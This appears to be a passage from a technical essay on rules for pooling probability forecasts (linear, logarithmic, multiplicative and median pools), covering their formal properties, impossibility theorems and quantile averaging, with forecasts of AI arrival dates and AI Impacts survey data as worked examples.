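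Dietrich and List warn that without this property, someone could influence the pooled opinion by choosing when to disclose information. In the example, the linear pool is 72% if a company publishes just before a survey closes, but 80% if it publishes just afterwards and the organizers update the pool themselves.

The linear pool's failure is less serious if we let the weights change with the evidence, as they should when the pool combines rival models. Suppose the test result had an 80% chance if AI will do most AI research by 2030 and a 20% chance otherwise. The forecaster at 20% gave the result a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and the forecaster at 80% gave it 68%. If we use these probabilities as the new weights, the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 80%, the same as pooling before updating.

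Elkin and Pettigrew argue that people's weights should sometimes change like this. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won the previous day's race. One thinks it probably won, and the other thinks it probably lost. When both learn that it won, the first racegoer's record improves, and she deserves more weight in forecasting the next race. A rule with fixed weights can't make this adjustment, so they do not regard the failure of external Bayesianity as a decisive objection to the linear pool.

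The statistician Dennis Lindley raised a more general objection, as did the statisticians Genest and Zidek in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). According to the summary in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a pool does not represent any one person's beliefs, so it need not behave as one person's beliefs should. This is persuasive when a pool only summarizes a survey, but less so when an agency acts on the pool and revises it as news arrives, because the agency is then using the pool as its own belief.

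Some authors nevertheless describe the multiplicative pool as externally Bayesian. Elkin and Pettigrew do so because they consider only evidence that rules out some of the listed outcomes. Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, explains why such evidence is a special case. If 2035 comes and AGI has not arrived, everyone removes the first period and rescales the others. With the reports (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the multiplicative pool then gives 75% to 2035–2049, whether the reports are pooled before or after this update. The order doesn't matter because the evidence multiplies the probability of each remaining outcome by one before rescaling, and counting a factor of one twice changes nothing. Most news about AI, such as a test result, makes some outcomes likelier without excluding any.

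A pooling rule can also be judged by how it responds to evidence that only one forecaster has seen. If only the forecaster at 80% sees the test result, the group gains one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so the pool should move from 50% to 80%. The multiplicative pool does this, since that forecaster's odds rise from 4 to 16, and multiplying by the other forecaster's odds of 0.25 gives 4, or 80%. The log pool reaches only 67% and the linear pool 57%. Dietrich and List call this property individualwise Bayesianity. It conflicts with external Bayesianity because it requires every weight to equal one, while external Bayesianity requires the weights to sum to one.

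### Independence preservation

A pooling rule preserves independence if events that every forecaster considers independent are also independent in the pooled forecast. For example, two forecasters might agree that a breakthrough in chip design by 2030 and an international treaty on AI by 2030 are independent. If one gives each event a 90% probability and the other gives each 10%, their probabilities that both events happen are 81% and 1%.

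Suppose two forecasters each treat two events as independent, and the first gives each event 90% while the second gives each 10%. The first forecaster then gives the four combinations (both events, only the first event, only the second event, neither) 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, and the second gives them 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The linear pool gives each event 50% and gives 41% to both happening, although independence would imply 25%. An analyst who uses the linear pool on each step of a scenario and then multiplies gets 25%, while one who pools the forecasters' final answers gets 41%. The log and multiplicative pools give 25% to both happening, because the product of the two forecasters' probabilities is the same for all four combinations.

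The median can also break independence. If three forecasters each treat two events as independent and give them probabilities of (90%, 10%), (50%, 50%) and (10%, 90%), the median for each event is 50%. Independence would then require a 25% probability that both happen, but the forecasters' probabilities for both are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

The connection that the linear pool creates between the two events can be legitimate. If one of the two forecasters has the right model and we don't know which, a chip breakthrough would be evidence that the optimist is right. The probability of a treaty should then rise from 50% to 0.41/0.50 = 82%, even though neither forecaster sees any link between the events. Dietrich and List suggest preserving independence only when it reflects the causal structure, since it may otherwise be accidental.

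Elkin and Pettigrew take the failure more seriously because of an argument that a group whose pool breaks independence will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the example, the group could pay 41 cents for a bet that pays one dollar if both events happen, as the linear pool implies, and sell the same bet for 25 cents because all its members agree that the events are independent. A group that used 41% consistently would avoid this loss, because the linear pool's probabilities are coherent.

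According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), the log and multiplicative pools preserve independence between whole variables but not always between two individual events. For example, suppose both forecasters give the breakthrough and the treaty 50% each and treat them as independent, but disagree about whether investment in AI would fall if both happened, one saying 80% and the other 20%. If the pooled outcomes also specify whether investment falls, the log pool gives each event 47% and gives 21.1% to both, where independence would require 22.4%. This happens because the disagreement about investment lowers the pooled probability of the outcomes in which both events happen.

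### Zeros

All four rules return zero when everyone reports zero, but they differ when only some forecasters do. Suppose two forecasters assign the three arrival periods probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The log and multiplicative pools give the middle period 100%, although neither forecaster gave it more than 50%. The linear pool gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). If a third forecaster answers (0.5, 0, 0.5), every period has a zero from at least one forecaster, so the log and multiplicative pools give no answer. Tammet and colleagues note that when software returns 50% for one source reporting 0% and another reporting 100%, that result comes from a convention, not from the rule.

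Dietrich defends giving a single forecaster such power on the grounds that a rational person who is certain of something presumably has conclusive evidence, which the group should accept. This would be reasonable for a panel of careful forecasters who reserve 0% for impossible events, but the defense fails when people use 0% for anything they consider very unlikely, as survey respondents often seem to do. Later evidence can't correct the mistake, because evidence multiplies the odds, and zero times any finite number is zero.

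Replacing each zero with a small number lets the log pool return an answer, but the answer depends on the replacement. Suppose nine researchers give an AI catastrophe a 10% probability and a tenth researcher gives it 0%. If we replace the zero with 1%, the log pool is 8.0%. If we replace it with 0.01%, the pool is 5.2%, and with one in a million, it is 3.4%. The linear pool is 9% with the zero left in, and the median is 10%.

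### The order of consultation

Someone who reads several forecasts over a month combines them one at a time, and it seems that the order should not affect the result. Suppose you start at 20% and move halfway to each new forecast. Reading 40% and then 80% takes you to 55%, but reading 80% first takes you to 45%, because the last forecast always gets half the weight. A running average gives the second forecast you read a weight of one third, so your starting estimate and both forecasts count equally, and you end at about 47% in either order.

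Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, study a harder case, in which the sources discuss different but related questions. Their reader follows two candidates in separate elections and gives these probabilities:

| | Second candidate wins | Second candidate loses |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate wins | 30% | 10% |
| First candidate loses | 20% | 40% |

One newspaper column gives the first candidate an 80% chance of winning, and another gives the second candidate 60%. After each column, the reader pools the columnist's probability for that candidate with their own, then adjusts their other probabilities by Jeffrey conditionalization, which leaves the probabilities conditional on that candidate winning or losing unchanged. For example, the reader gave the second candidate a 75% chance if the first won, and this stays at 75% when the first candidate's chances change.

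With the multiplicative pool, the order of the columns makes no difference. The reader starts with proportions of 3:1:2:4 for the four combinations (both win, only the first wins, only the second wins, neither wins). In the first column, the columnist gives the first candidate an 80% chance of winning, so the reader multiplies the proportions by 8, 8, 2 and 2. For the second column, the reader multiplies them by 6, 4, 6 and 4. Either order leads to 18:4:3:4, which gives the second candidate a 72% chance of winning.

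With the other rules, the result depends on the order of reading. Under the linear pool, the second candidate ends at 59% if the reader starts with the column about the first candidate, and at 63% otherwise. The log pool gives 60% and 64% in the same two cases. Someone who reads one forecast about AI coding and another about AI research faces the same problem, because news about either changes what they should expect of the other.

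Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the multiplicative pool is the only rule that always avoids this and also meets four conditions. The rule must treat the two people symmetrically, turn two reports of 50% into 50%, and respond continuously to changes in the reports. When one person reports 50%, the result must also rise with the other person's probability. Their argument covers only people who are equally competent and well informed, and they accept that order should sometimes matter, for example when a pundit gives wild opinions if you consult a rival first.

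Pettigrew and Weisberg's second argument for the multiplicative pool, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, concerns opinions about chances, such as the rate at which an AI system fails at a task.

The argument from order has a drawback, because under the multiplicative pool a report of 50% never changes anyone's mind. That makes sense if 50% means that the other person knows nothing about the question. But if you give an event one chance in 100,000 and a specialist who has studied it closely says 50%, the pool leaves you at one in 100,000. The rule also still tends to count shared evidence twice, so a reader whose sources all rely on the same few studies can reach the same wrong answer whatever order they read them in.

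### The four rules compared

Counting properties is a poor way to choose a rule. Koliander and colleagues compare ten rules on twelve properties, and a rule that copies one forecaster and ignores the rest has ten of the twelve. The table below covers questions with three or more outcomes except where noted.

| Property | Linear pool | Log pool | Multiplicative pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
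| Coherence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marginalization | Yes | No | No | No |
| Event-wise independence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Unanimity on all outcomes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unanimity on a single event | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stays within the range of reports | Yes | Only on yes/no questions | No | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Only if the evidence just rules out outcomes | Only on yes/no questions with an odd number of forecasters |
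| Counts one person's private evidence in full | No | No | Yes | No |
| Preserves independence between whole variables | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preserves independence between any two events | No | No | No | No |
| Prevents a single zero from deciding the result | Yes | No | No | Yes, with three or more forecasters |
| Same result in any order of consultation | No | No | Yes | No |

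## Why no rule can have every desirable property

None of the four rules in the table has every property, and no new formula could. Since the early 1980s, statisticians and philosophers have proved that some of these properties each hold for only one family of rules, and that certain pairs hold together only if the rule copies one forecaster. Someone who pools AI forecasts therefore has to choose which properties to give up.

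### Marginalization and the linear pool

In *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, Wagner (2014) credits the statistician Kevin McConway with showing that marginalization and event-wise independence are equivalent. Wagner adds a condition called zero preservation, which requires the pool to give an outcome 0% if every forecaster does. He proves that with three or more outcomes, the only rules that meet both event-wise independence and zero preservation are linear pools with the same weights for every outcome.

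The proof compares two sets of forecasts. Take three periods in which AGI might arrive: before 2035, from 2035 to 2049, and later or never. Let x be the list of the forecasters' probabilities for the first period and y the list for the second. Event-wise independence means that some function f₁ turns x into the pooled probability of the first period, and likewise f₂ and f₃ for the others. The pooled probabilities must sum to one:

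f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(1 − x − y) = 1.

Now let every forecaster move all their probability for the first period into the second. By zero preservation, the first period gets nothing:

f₂(x + y) + f₃(1 − x − y) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f₂(x + y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y). Setting y to zero shows that f₁ and f₂ are the same function, which we can call f. This function is also additive across forecasters, so each person contributes separately to the pool. For example, f(0.6, 0.2) = f(0.6, 0) + f(0, 0.2). A contribution that is additive and never negative must be proportional to the person's report, so the two contributions here are 0.6w₁ and 0.2w₂. The weights sum to one because the pool must give 100% to an outcome that everyone considers certain.

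The theorem does not cover yes/no questions. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, note that many non-linear rules meet both conditions when a question has only two outcomes. A forecasting site that asks only whether AGI will arrive by 2035 can use the log pool and still meet both conditions. If the site asks for a distribution over several periods, and the result must not depend on how it divided the years, it has to average probabilities. It then can't extremize the result, or give one forecaster more weight for the near term and another more for the long term.

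Wagner shows that without zero preservation, a rule with event-wise independence can also mix in a fixed distribution, for example by giving two forecasters 40% of the weight each and a historical base rate the remaining 20%. Some weights can also be negative. With three periods, one such rule turns a single forecaster's (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), so the pool gives the lowest probability to the period the forecaster finds most likely. We can exclude such rules by requiring that the pooled probability of an outcome never fall when everyone's probability for it rises.

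Rounding also limits the choice of rule. Wagner reports that if the forecasters and the pool may use only whole percentages, and there are three or more outcomes, event-wise independence leaves only rules that copy one forecaster or return the same distribution whatever the forecasts are. Rounding an average to the nearest percent doesn't solve this, because the results may not add up to 100%. If two people answer (20%, 30%, 50%) and (25%, 30%, 45%), the averages are 22.5%, 30% and 47.5%, and rounding the halves up gives a total of 101%. Allowing the pool more decimal places than the forecasts solves the problem.

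Under the most extreme restriction, forecasters can answer only 0% or 100%, so they give verdicts instead of probabilities. Dietrich and List (2017) point out in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* that the same kinds of requirements that lead to the linear pool for probabilities lead to dictatorship for verdicts. This is a good reason to ask a panel for probabilities even when the final decision is yes or no.

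### External Bayesianity and the log pool

The log pool has a similar theorem. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, considers people who report distributions over an unknown quantity and agree on how likely new data would be given each possible value of that quantity. Under certain regularity conditions, the log pool with non-negative weights that sum to one is the only formula that gives the same result whether the group updates on the data before or after pooling.

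A short argument shows why, under some simplifying assumptions. Let the pooled odds between any two outcomes depend only on the forecasters' odds between those two outcomes, through a continuous function R that is the same for every pair and never falls when someone's odds rise. Odds multiply along a chain of outcomes. If an early arrival is twice as likely as a middling one, and a middling one three times as likely as a late one, then an early arrival is six times as likely as a late one. The pooled odds must multiply in the same way, so

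R(r × s) = R(r) × R(s),

where r and s list the forecasters' odds for two neighboring pairs. Taking logarithms turns this into the additive equation from the previous proof, so the pooled log-odds must be a weighted sum of the forecasters' log-odds. As before, shared evidence counts exactly once only if the weights sum to one.

External Bayesianity alone does not single out the log pool. The median also has this property on yes/no questions with an odd number of forecasters. So does a rule that doubles the odds given by the log pool, even though it turns a unanimous 20% into 33%. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the formulas with the property and gives conditions under which only the log pool remains.

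The requirement also applies to uncertain evidence, such as a plausible rumor about a company's unpublished results. Wagner (2010) shows in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* that a rule is externally Bayesian exactly when it gives the same answer whether forecasts are pooled before or after a form of Jeffrey conditionalization.

If a pooling rule for AI forecasts is externally Bayesian, a single forecast of 0% can decide the result, and splitting one time period in two can change the pooled probabilities of the other periods. External Bayesianity also rules out extremizing. Suppose an organization multiplies the pooled log-odds by 1.5. A test result that triples every forecaster's odds then multiplies the pooled odds by 3^1.5, or about 5.2, if the forecasters update before pooling, but only by 3 if the organization updates the pool itself.

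### Combinations that leave one forecaster

In a second 1984 paper, on a conflict between two axioms, Genest showed that any pooling rule satisfying both marginalization and external Bayesianity ignores every opinion except one.

The previous results explain most of this. Marginalization leaves only linear pools, possibly mixed with a fixed distribution. External Bayesianity excludes the fixed distribution, because it would still give probability to periods that the evidence has ruled out. When the remaining ordinary linear pool is updated by Bayes' rule, each forecaster's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence. If the weights can't change, updating each forecast before pooling gives a different answer from updating the pool itself whenever the forecasters disagreed about how likely the evidence was and still disagree after seeing it.

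Unequal weights make the gap smaller but do not close it. For the forecasters at 20% and 80% who saw a test result, equal weights gave 80% or 72%, depending on the order. With 90% of the weight on the forecaster at 20%, the two answers are 58% and 54%. The answers agree only when one forecaster has all the weight.

Copying one forecaster can be reasonable. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of an intelligence chief who reads every report while each officer sees only some. If they all began with the same prior, the group loses nothing by adopting the chief's probabilities. An AI forecaster seldom has all the information the others have, since employees of different companies each know things the others don't.

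Independence preservation conflicts with event-wise independence in a similar way. Lehrer and Wagner prove that with three or more outcomes, only a rule that copies one forecaster can have both properties along with zero preservation. Since event-wise independence and zero preservation already imply a linear pool, the proof needs only one example in which every pool that mixes the forecasts fails. Here is one of theirs, with periods for the arrival of AGI as the outcomes:

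| | Before 2030 | 2030s | 2040s | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Second forecaster | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

Consider the events "AGI arrives before 2040" and "AGI arrives between 2030 and 2049". The first forecaster gives them 1/3 and 2/3, and the second gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Both events happen only if AGI arrives in the 2030s, which each forecaster gives 2/9, the product of 1/3 and 2/3. Both forecasters therefore treat the events as independent. If the first forecaster has weight w, the pool preserves this only if

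(2/3 − w/3)(1/3 + w/3) = 2/9,

and the only solutions are w = 0 and w = 1. With equal weights, each event gets 50%, so independence would require 25% for the 2030s, but the pool gives 22%.

Robert Laddaga, a critic of averaging, held that people usually have theoretical reasons for thinking events independent. Lehrer and Wagner replied that a bettor's probabilities might happen to make "horse a or b wins" independent of "horse b or c wins", but the bettor would hardly care, and a group has no reason to preserve the coincidence. The same is true of the overlapping periods in the table. Lehrer and Wagner accept that independence matters in other cases, such as repeated trials, where averaging can produce puzzling results.

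Even if we give up event-wise independence, a large class of plausible rules for five or more outcomes can preserve every shared judgment of independence only by copying one forecaster. This is another reason to protect only the judgments of independence that have a causal basis.

### What a Bayesian would conclude from the reports

We can also judge a rule by comparing its result with what an ideal Bayesian would believe after hearing every report. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) makes this comparison for people who share a prior that gives every outcome some probability. Each person learns a fact that rules out some outcomes, updates on it, and announces a full distribution. Everyone knows what the others might have learned, so each announcement reveals the evidence behind it.

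Suppose that one of four companies, A, B, C or D, will be the first to automate its AI research, and that two forecasters start by giving each a 25% chance. One learns that D has abandoned the attempt and gives A, B and C one third each. The other learns that B and C have abandoned it and gives A and D one half each. Together they know that it will be A. The log pool gives A 100%, while the linear pool gives A 42% and gives the rest to companies that one of the forecasters has ruled out.

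Baccelli and Stewart prove that in this setting, the log pool always matches the Bayesian answer. The pool gives zero probability to any outcome that a forecaster has ruled out. For the remaining outcomes, each forecaster's probabilities are the prior probabilities times a constant. Their weighted geometric mean is also the prior times a constant, so rescaling it to sum to one gives the Bayesian answer. The result is the same for any positive weights that sum to one. The linear pool with positive weights matches the Bayesian answer only when everyone has learned the same thing.

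This result is consistent with the earlier finding that separate evidence calls for the multiplicative pool, because the two cases differ in what people report. If we asked the two forecasters only whether the winner will be A or C, they would say 67% and 50%. The log pool of those answers is 59%, although together they know the answer is yes. The log pool works only when people report probabilities for outcomes described so finely that each piece of evidence just rules some of them out. A benchmark result that makes early AGI more likely doesn't rule outcomes out in this way unless the forecasters also include the possible benchmark results in their list of outcomes.

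The linear pool fails even when each forecaster reports a single probability. Baccelli and Stewart cite earlier proofs that with a shared prior and fixed positive weights, it can match the Bayesian answer only if the forecasters always report the same number. Someone who has heard all the reports knows at least as much as each forecaster, so their probability should vary at least as much from question to question. An average of differing reports varies too little. This result does not affect the case for averaging rival models, whose forecasts do not come from private evidence and a shared prior.

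Baccelli and Stewart also conclude that, in their setting, the log pool goes outside the range of the reports on some event exactly when the group as a whole knows more than any one member. They further conclude that the log pool does not change when the forecasters hear each other's reports and update. In the example of the four companies, the linear pool would jump from 42% to 100%. A panel using the linear pool would see this kind of jump if it showed its members each other's forecasts and then asked again.

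The assumptions are very strong for AI forecasting, where experts start from different priors, rarely publish full distributions, and sometimes give 0% to outcomes they have not ruled out. Baccelli and Stewart partly relax the assumptions of a shared prior and full reports, and find that the log pool still has an advantage over the linear pool.

### Pooling fewer events

The theorems about the linear pool assume that the group needs a probability for every combination of events, but Dietrich and List note that real panels don't. Two logically independent yes/no questions generate 16 compound events, and five generate more than four billion. If the panel pools only the questions it cares about, some non-linear rules can pool each question separately and still produce coherent probabilities.

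Suppose a panel pools only "AGI by 2035" and "AGI by 2050". If it takes the log pool of the answers to each question, the earlier deadline will never come out more likely than the later one, so the results are coherent. Now suppose one forecaster gives 60% to AGI by 2035 and 20% to AGI in the years from 2035 to 2049, and another gives 20% and 60%. The log pool is 38% for 2035 and 80% for 2050, which implies 42% for the years from 2035 to 2049. But the forecasts for those years are also 60% and 20%, the same pair that gave 38% for the first period. The conflict returns whenever someone needs a probability that the panel did not pool directly.

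Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose a different restriction, in which the group chooses some basic events as premises and pools the forecasts for each premise separately. It then derives all other probabilities from these results and an estimate of how the premises are correlated. They argue that this resembles how a person reasons, since someone asked about "rain and heat" would first consider rain and heat separately. It also avoids relying on agreement that people reached for incompatible reasons.

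Under this approach, the group can contradict all its members. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2040 an 80% chance and thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. Another gives AGI a 10% chance and thinks it has an 80% chance of causing one. Each puts the overall risk at 8%. If the group averages the two premises, it gets 45% for each and an overall risk of about 20%. If it instead treated the catastrophe itself as a premise, it would get 8%. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test identifies the basic events, so whoever writes the survey can affect the answer. And if the premises have enough logical connections, the group must still use a linear pool for them to meet the requirements.

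### Returning a set of probabilities

A group could also decline to choose a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew describe rules that return imprecise probabilities, so that forecasts of 20% and 40% become the range from 20% to 40%. The simplest of these rules keeps the set of forecasts.

Keeping the forecasts as a set avoids the conflicts because each one remains a coherent distribution. We can merge periods or update on a test result in each forecast, and the set is the same whether we do this before or after collecting them. Events that every forecaster considers independent also remain independent in each member of the set. If we fill in the range with mixtures of the forecasts, we lose this independence property, since every mixture is a linear pool.

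Keeping a set of forecasts also lets the group avoid bets that some members expect to lose money. If the forecasts are 20% and 80%, the group can agree to pay at most 20 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the event happens, and to sell it for at least 80 cents. But the group then won't trade at any price in between.

The main drawback for policy is that a set of forecasts may not settle a decision. If two forecasters put the chance of an accident at 1% and 12%, and a safeguard is worth buying above 5%, an agency cannot tell from the set whether to buy it. The agency needs a further rule, such as acting on the highest credible figure, and must then decide again whom to trust. The problem is worse with large surveys. The AI researchers' answers on extinction ran from 0% to 100%, and no ordinary evidence can narrow that range, because updating never moves a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%.

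### Whether to give up external Bayesianity

People who need a single number for every event have to give up a desirable property, and they disagree about which one. According to the forum post *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, Mennen considers the log pool's failure of marginalization a drawback and would rather give up external Bayesianity, arguing that evidence about an event should also change how much we trust each forecaster.

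In the test result example, the forecaster at 80% had given the result a probability of 68%, and the forecaster at 20% had given it 32%, so the first seems to deserve about twice the weight. With weights of 0.68 and 0.32, the log pool of their updated forecasts is 87%. External Bayesianity requires 80%, as if we had learned nothing from the result about which forecaster is more credible.

In this example, however, using the new weights in the log pool counts the evidence twice. If one of the forecasters has the right model and we trusted them equally at first, the correct answer is 80%. The linear pool gives 80% only with the new weights, but the log pool gives it with the old ones. The match is exact because the two forecasts are equally far from 50%. A higher figure would make sense only if the test result also showed something more general, such as that the first forecaster had been careless.

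External Bayesianity is also narrower than the objection implies, because it applies only when the forecasters agree on how likely the evidence would be under each outcome. People with rival models of AI progress often disagree about this. For example, someone who expects AI to speed up its own development and someone who expects a chip shortage may give different probabilities to a sudden jump in benchmark scores, even if both assume AGI will arrive by 2035. External Bayesianity does not cover such cases, so changing the weights does not violate it.

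Elkin and Pettigrew defend the property with a case about responsibility. Suppose a company's product has injured people, and the board is liable if its collective probability of injury was above some threshold. The verdict is arbitrary if it depends on whether we pool the members' opinions before or after accounting for their shared evidence.

Dietrich is more critical of averaging with fixed weights. He distinguishes six versions of the requirement that a group update as a Bayesian would, which differ in who learns the evidence and whether the group has a probability for it. Averaging with fixed weights fails all six, which he calls "a death penalty" for the rule if one accepts Bayesian updating. A group that uses the rule can also lose money. Before the test result, the linear pool would have the group pay 80 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if AI does most AI research by 2030, with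 the bet cancelled if the result doesn't appear. After the result, the members' new average is 72%, so the group would sell the same bet for 72 cents. It loses 8 cents whenever the result appears, and a small side bet on the result can make the loss certain.

But Dietrich assumes that the group's opinion depends only on its members' current opinions. A linear pool whose weights change with the evidence also depends on their past forecasts, and it avoids both the inconsistency and the losing bets. For an AI panel, the choice may therefore depend on what records the organizers keep. If they keep each person's forecasts and can work out how probable each person considered the news, they can reweight and average again whenever there is news. If they have only the pooled figure and want to update it between surveys, the log pool is the safer choice, provided that the panelists would agree on what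 the news means.

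## Pooling forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a curve that gives a probability for every deadline, so pooling these forecasts involves a choice that doesn't arise with yes/no questions. We can average the probabilities that forecasters give for the same date, or the dates they give for the same probability. When forecasters disagree as much as they do about AGI, the two methods can give arrival dates that are years or even decades apart.

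### Three ways to combine two curves

Suppose two forecasters each give a normal distribution (a bell curve) for the arrival year. Forecaster A's has a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 2 years, and forecaster B's has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 10 years. A therefore puts about a two-thirds chance on arrival between 2028 and 2032, and B puts the same chance on arrival between 2040 and 2060.

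Averaging probabilities means taking the linear pool at each date. A gives AGI an almost 100% chance of arriving by 2040 and B gives it a 16% chance, so the pool gives it 58%. The pool reaches 50% early in 2033, when A is at 95% and B is at 5%. The pooled distribution has one peak near 2030 and a lower, wider one near 2050.

Quantile averaging means averaging dates. A forecaster's 10% quantile is the date by which they give AGI a 10% chance of having arrived. This is 2027 for A and 2037 for B, so the average is 2032. In general, the date z standard deviations from each forecaster's mean is 2030 + 2z for A and 2050 + 10z for B, so the average is 2040 + 6z. The result is a normal distribution with a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 6 years. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and its most likely arrival year is also 2040, which A considers almost impossible.

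The log pool takes the geometric mean of the two densities (the probability per year around each date) and rescales the result. If both distributions are normal, the pooled distribution is also normal, and its mean is an average of the forecasters' means, each weighted by one divided by that forecaster's variance (the square of the standard deviation). A's variance is 4 and B's is 100, so A's mean counts 25 times as much as B's. The pooled mean is 2030 + 20/26, or about 2031, and the pooled probability of arrival by 2040 is more than 99.9%.

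| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Probability by 2040 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | over 99.9% | 2 years |
| Forecaster B | 2037 | 2050 | 2063 | 16% | 10 years |
| Averaging probabilities | 2028 | 2033 | 2058 | 58% | 12.3 years |
| Averaging quantiles | 2032 | 2040 | 2048 | 50% | 6 years |
| Log pool of densities | 2027 | 2031 | 2034 | over 99.9% | 2.8 years |

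If A and B hold rival theories of AI progress and one of them is right, averaging their probabilities gives the correct answer. Quantile averaging works better when forecasters agree about how uncertain the date is but each tends to guess too early or too late, because errors in opposite directions then partly cancel. The log pool suits forecasters who are confident only when they have strong evidence. If A is merely overconfident, the log pool gives almost no influence to B's more cautious forecast.

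We can also average the log-odds at each date, treating each statement such as "AGI by 2040" as a yes/no question. For A and B, this gives a median of 2033, the same as averaging probabilities, but a probability of about 99.9% by 2040. The result differs from the log pool of the densities because the log pool lacks marginalization, so the answer depends on whether we pool single years or merge them first. Atkinson averaged log-odds this way to re-pool the individual forecasts behind one group's AGI timeline, and got 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, close to the group's original pooled forecast.

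### Calibration and sharpness

A narrower distribution is sharper, but sharpness is useful only if the distribution is also calibrated. For example, the true value should fall inside the stated 90% ranges about 90% of the time.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that the linear pool's variance equals the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. The quantile average's variance is never larger than the average of the forecasters' variances. For A and B, the average variance is 52 and the variance of the means is 100, so the linear pool has a variance of 152. The quantile average has a variance of 36.

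The quantile average therefore does not widen when forecasters disagree more. If B's mean moved from 2050 to 2150, the quantile average would move to 2090, but its standard deviation would still be 6 years. A reader who saw only the pooled curve could not tell that the forecasters' means were more than a century apart. The log pool of two normal distributions has the same defect.

The linear pool can be too wide. Suppose the arrival date depends on two independent factors, the supply of chips and the pace of new ideas, and each contributes a standard deviation of 3 years. One expert knows how the chip supply will turn out, and the other knows how fast new ideas will come. Each reports a calibrated distribution with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average of their central dates has a typical error of 2.1 years, but the linear pool has a typical standard deviation of 3.7 years. The quantile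 average has a standard deviation of 3 years, which is also too wide, but by less.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that averaging probabilities (the linear pool) and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, and that the quantile average is always sharper. They tested both methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

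Cooke's tests, by contrast, favored the equally weighted linear pool over the quantile average on calibration. They cover 49 studies in which 530 experts gave distributions for quantities in their own fields, including 580 whose true values the analysts knew. For each study, Cooke tested whether the true values fell where a calibrated distribution would put them. At the 5% significance level, the quantile average failed in 28 studies and the linear pool in 2. The quantile average was about twice as informative on Cooke's measure of sharpness, but this was often false precision. Most studies had only 10 to 16 test questions, so passing is weak evidence of good calibration, but the quantile average's 28 failures are hard to dismiss.

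Much of the difference may come from the experts. Only 26% of the experts in Cooke's studies passed the same test individually. When individual ranges are too narrow, the extra width of a linear pool helps correct for this. Economists forecasting growth over the next year or two also work from much the same data, so their disagreements may be mostly noise that averaging can cancel. AI timelines look more like Cooke's cases, because the forecasters disagree about how the technology works and few have shown that their ranges are calibrated. But neither set of tests involved forecasting dates decades away.

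Other rules fall between these two. Taylor and Meng mention trimmed pools, which leave out some distributions to control the width of the result. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median probability at each date, and says this is better calibrated than averaging probabilities if the experts are independent and individually calibrated. These are strong assumptions to make about AI forecasters.

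With an odd number of forecasters, taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates. For example, the median probability for 2040 is at least 30% exactly when most forecasters give at least 30% by 2040, which means that most of their 30% dates fall in or before 2040. With an even number, the usual median averages the two middle values, so the two methods can give different curves. For A and B, averaging the probabilities gives a median date of 2033, while averaging the dates gives 2040.

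### How the AI Impacts surveys pooled their answers

The best-known timelines for advanced AI come from surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the pooled forecasts, the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50% in 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. The 2023 survey seems to be the latest, although a journal published it in October 2025. Its answers are too old to serve as a current forecast, but they show how the pooling rules work on real data.

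Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. They fitted a gamma curve to the answers of each of the 1,714 respondents. This curve begins at the survey date and has a long tail into the future. They then averaged the curves from both groups at each year, giving every respondent equal weight.

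Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that two of the alternatives were unusable. Quantile averaging fails because a few enormous answers determine the average date. The median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean about 457,000 years. When probabilities are averaged instead, no single answer can move the result by more than 1/1,714.

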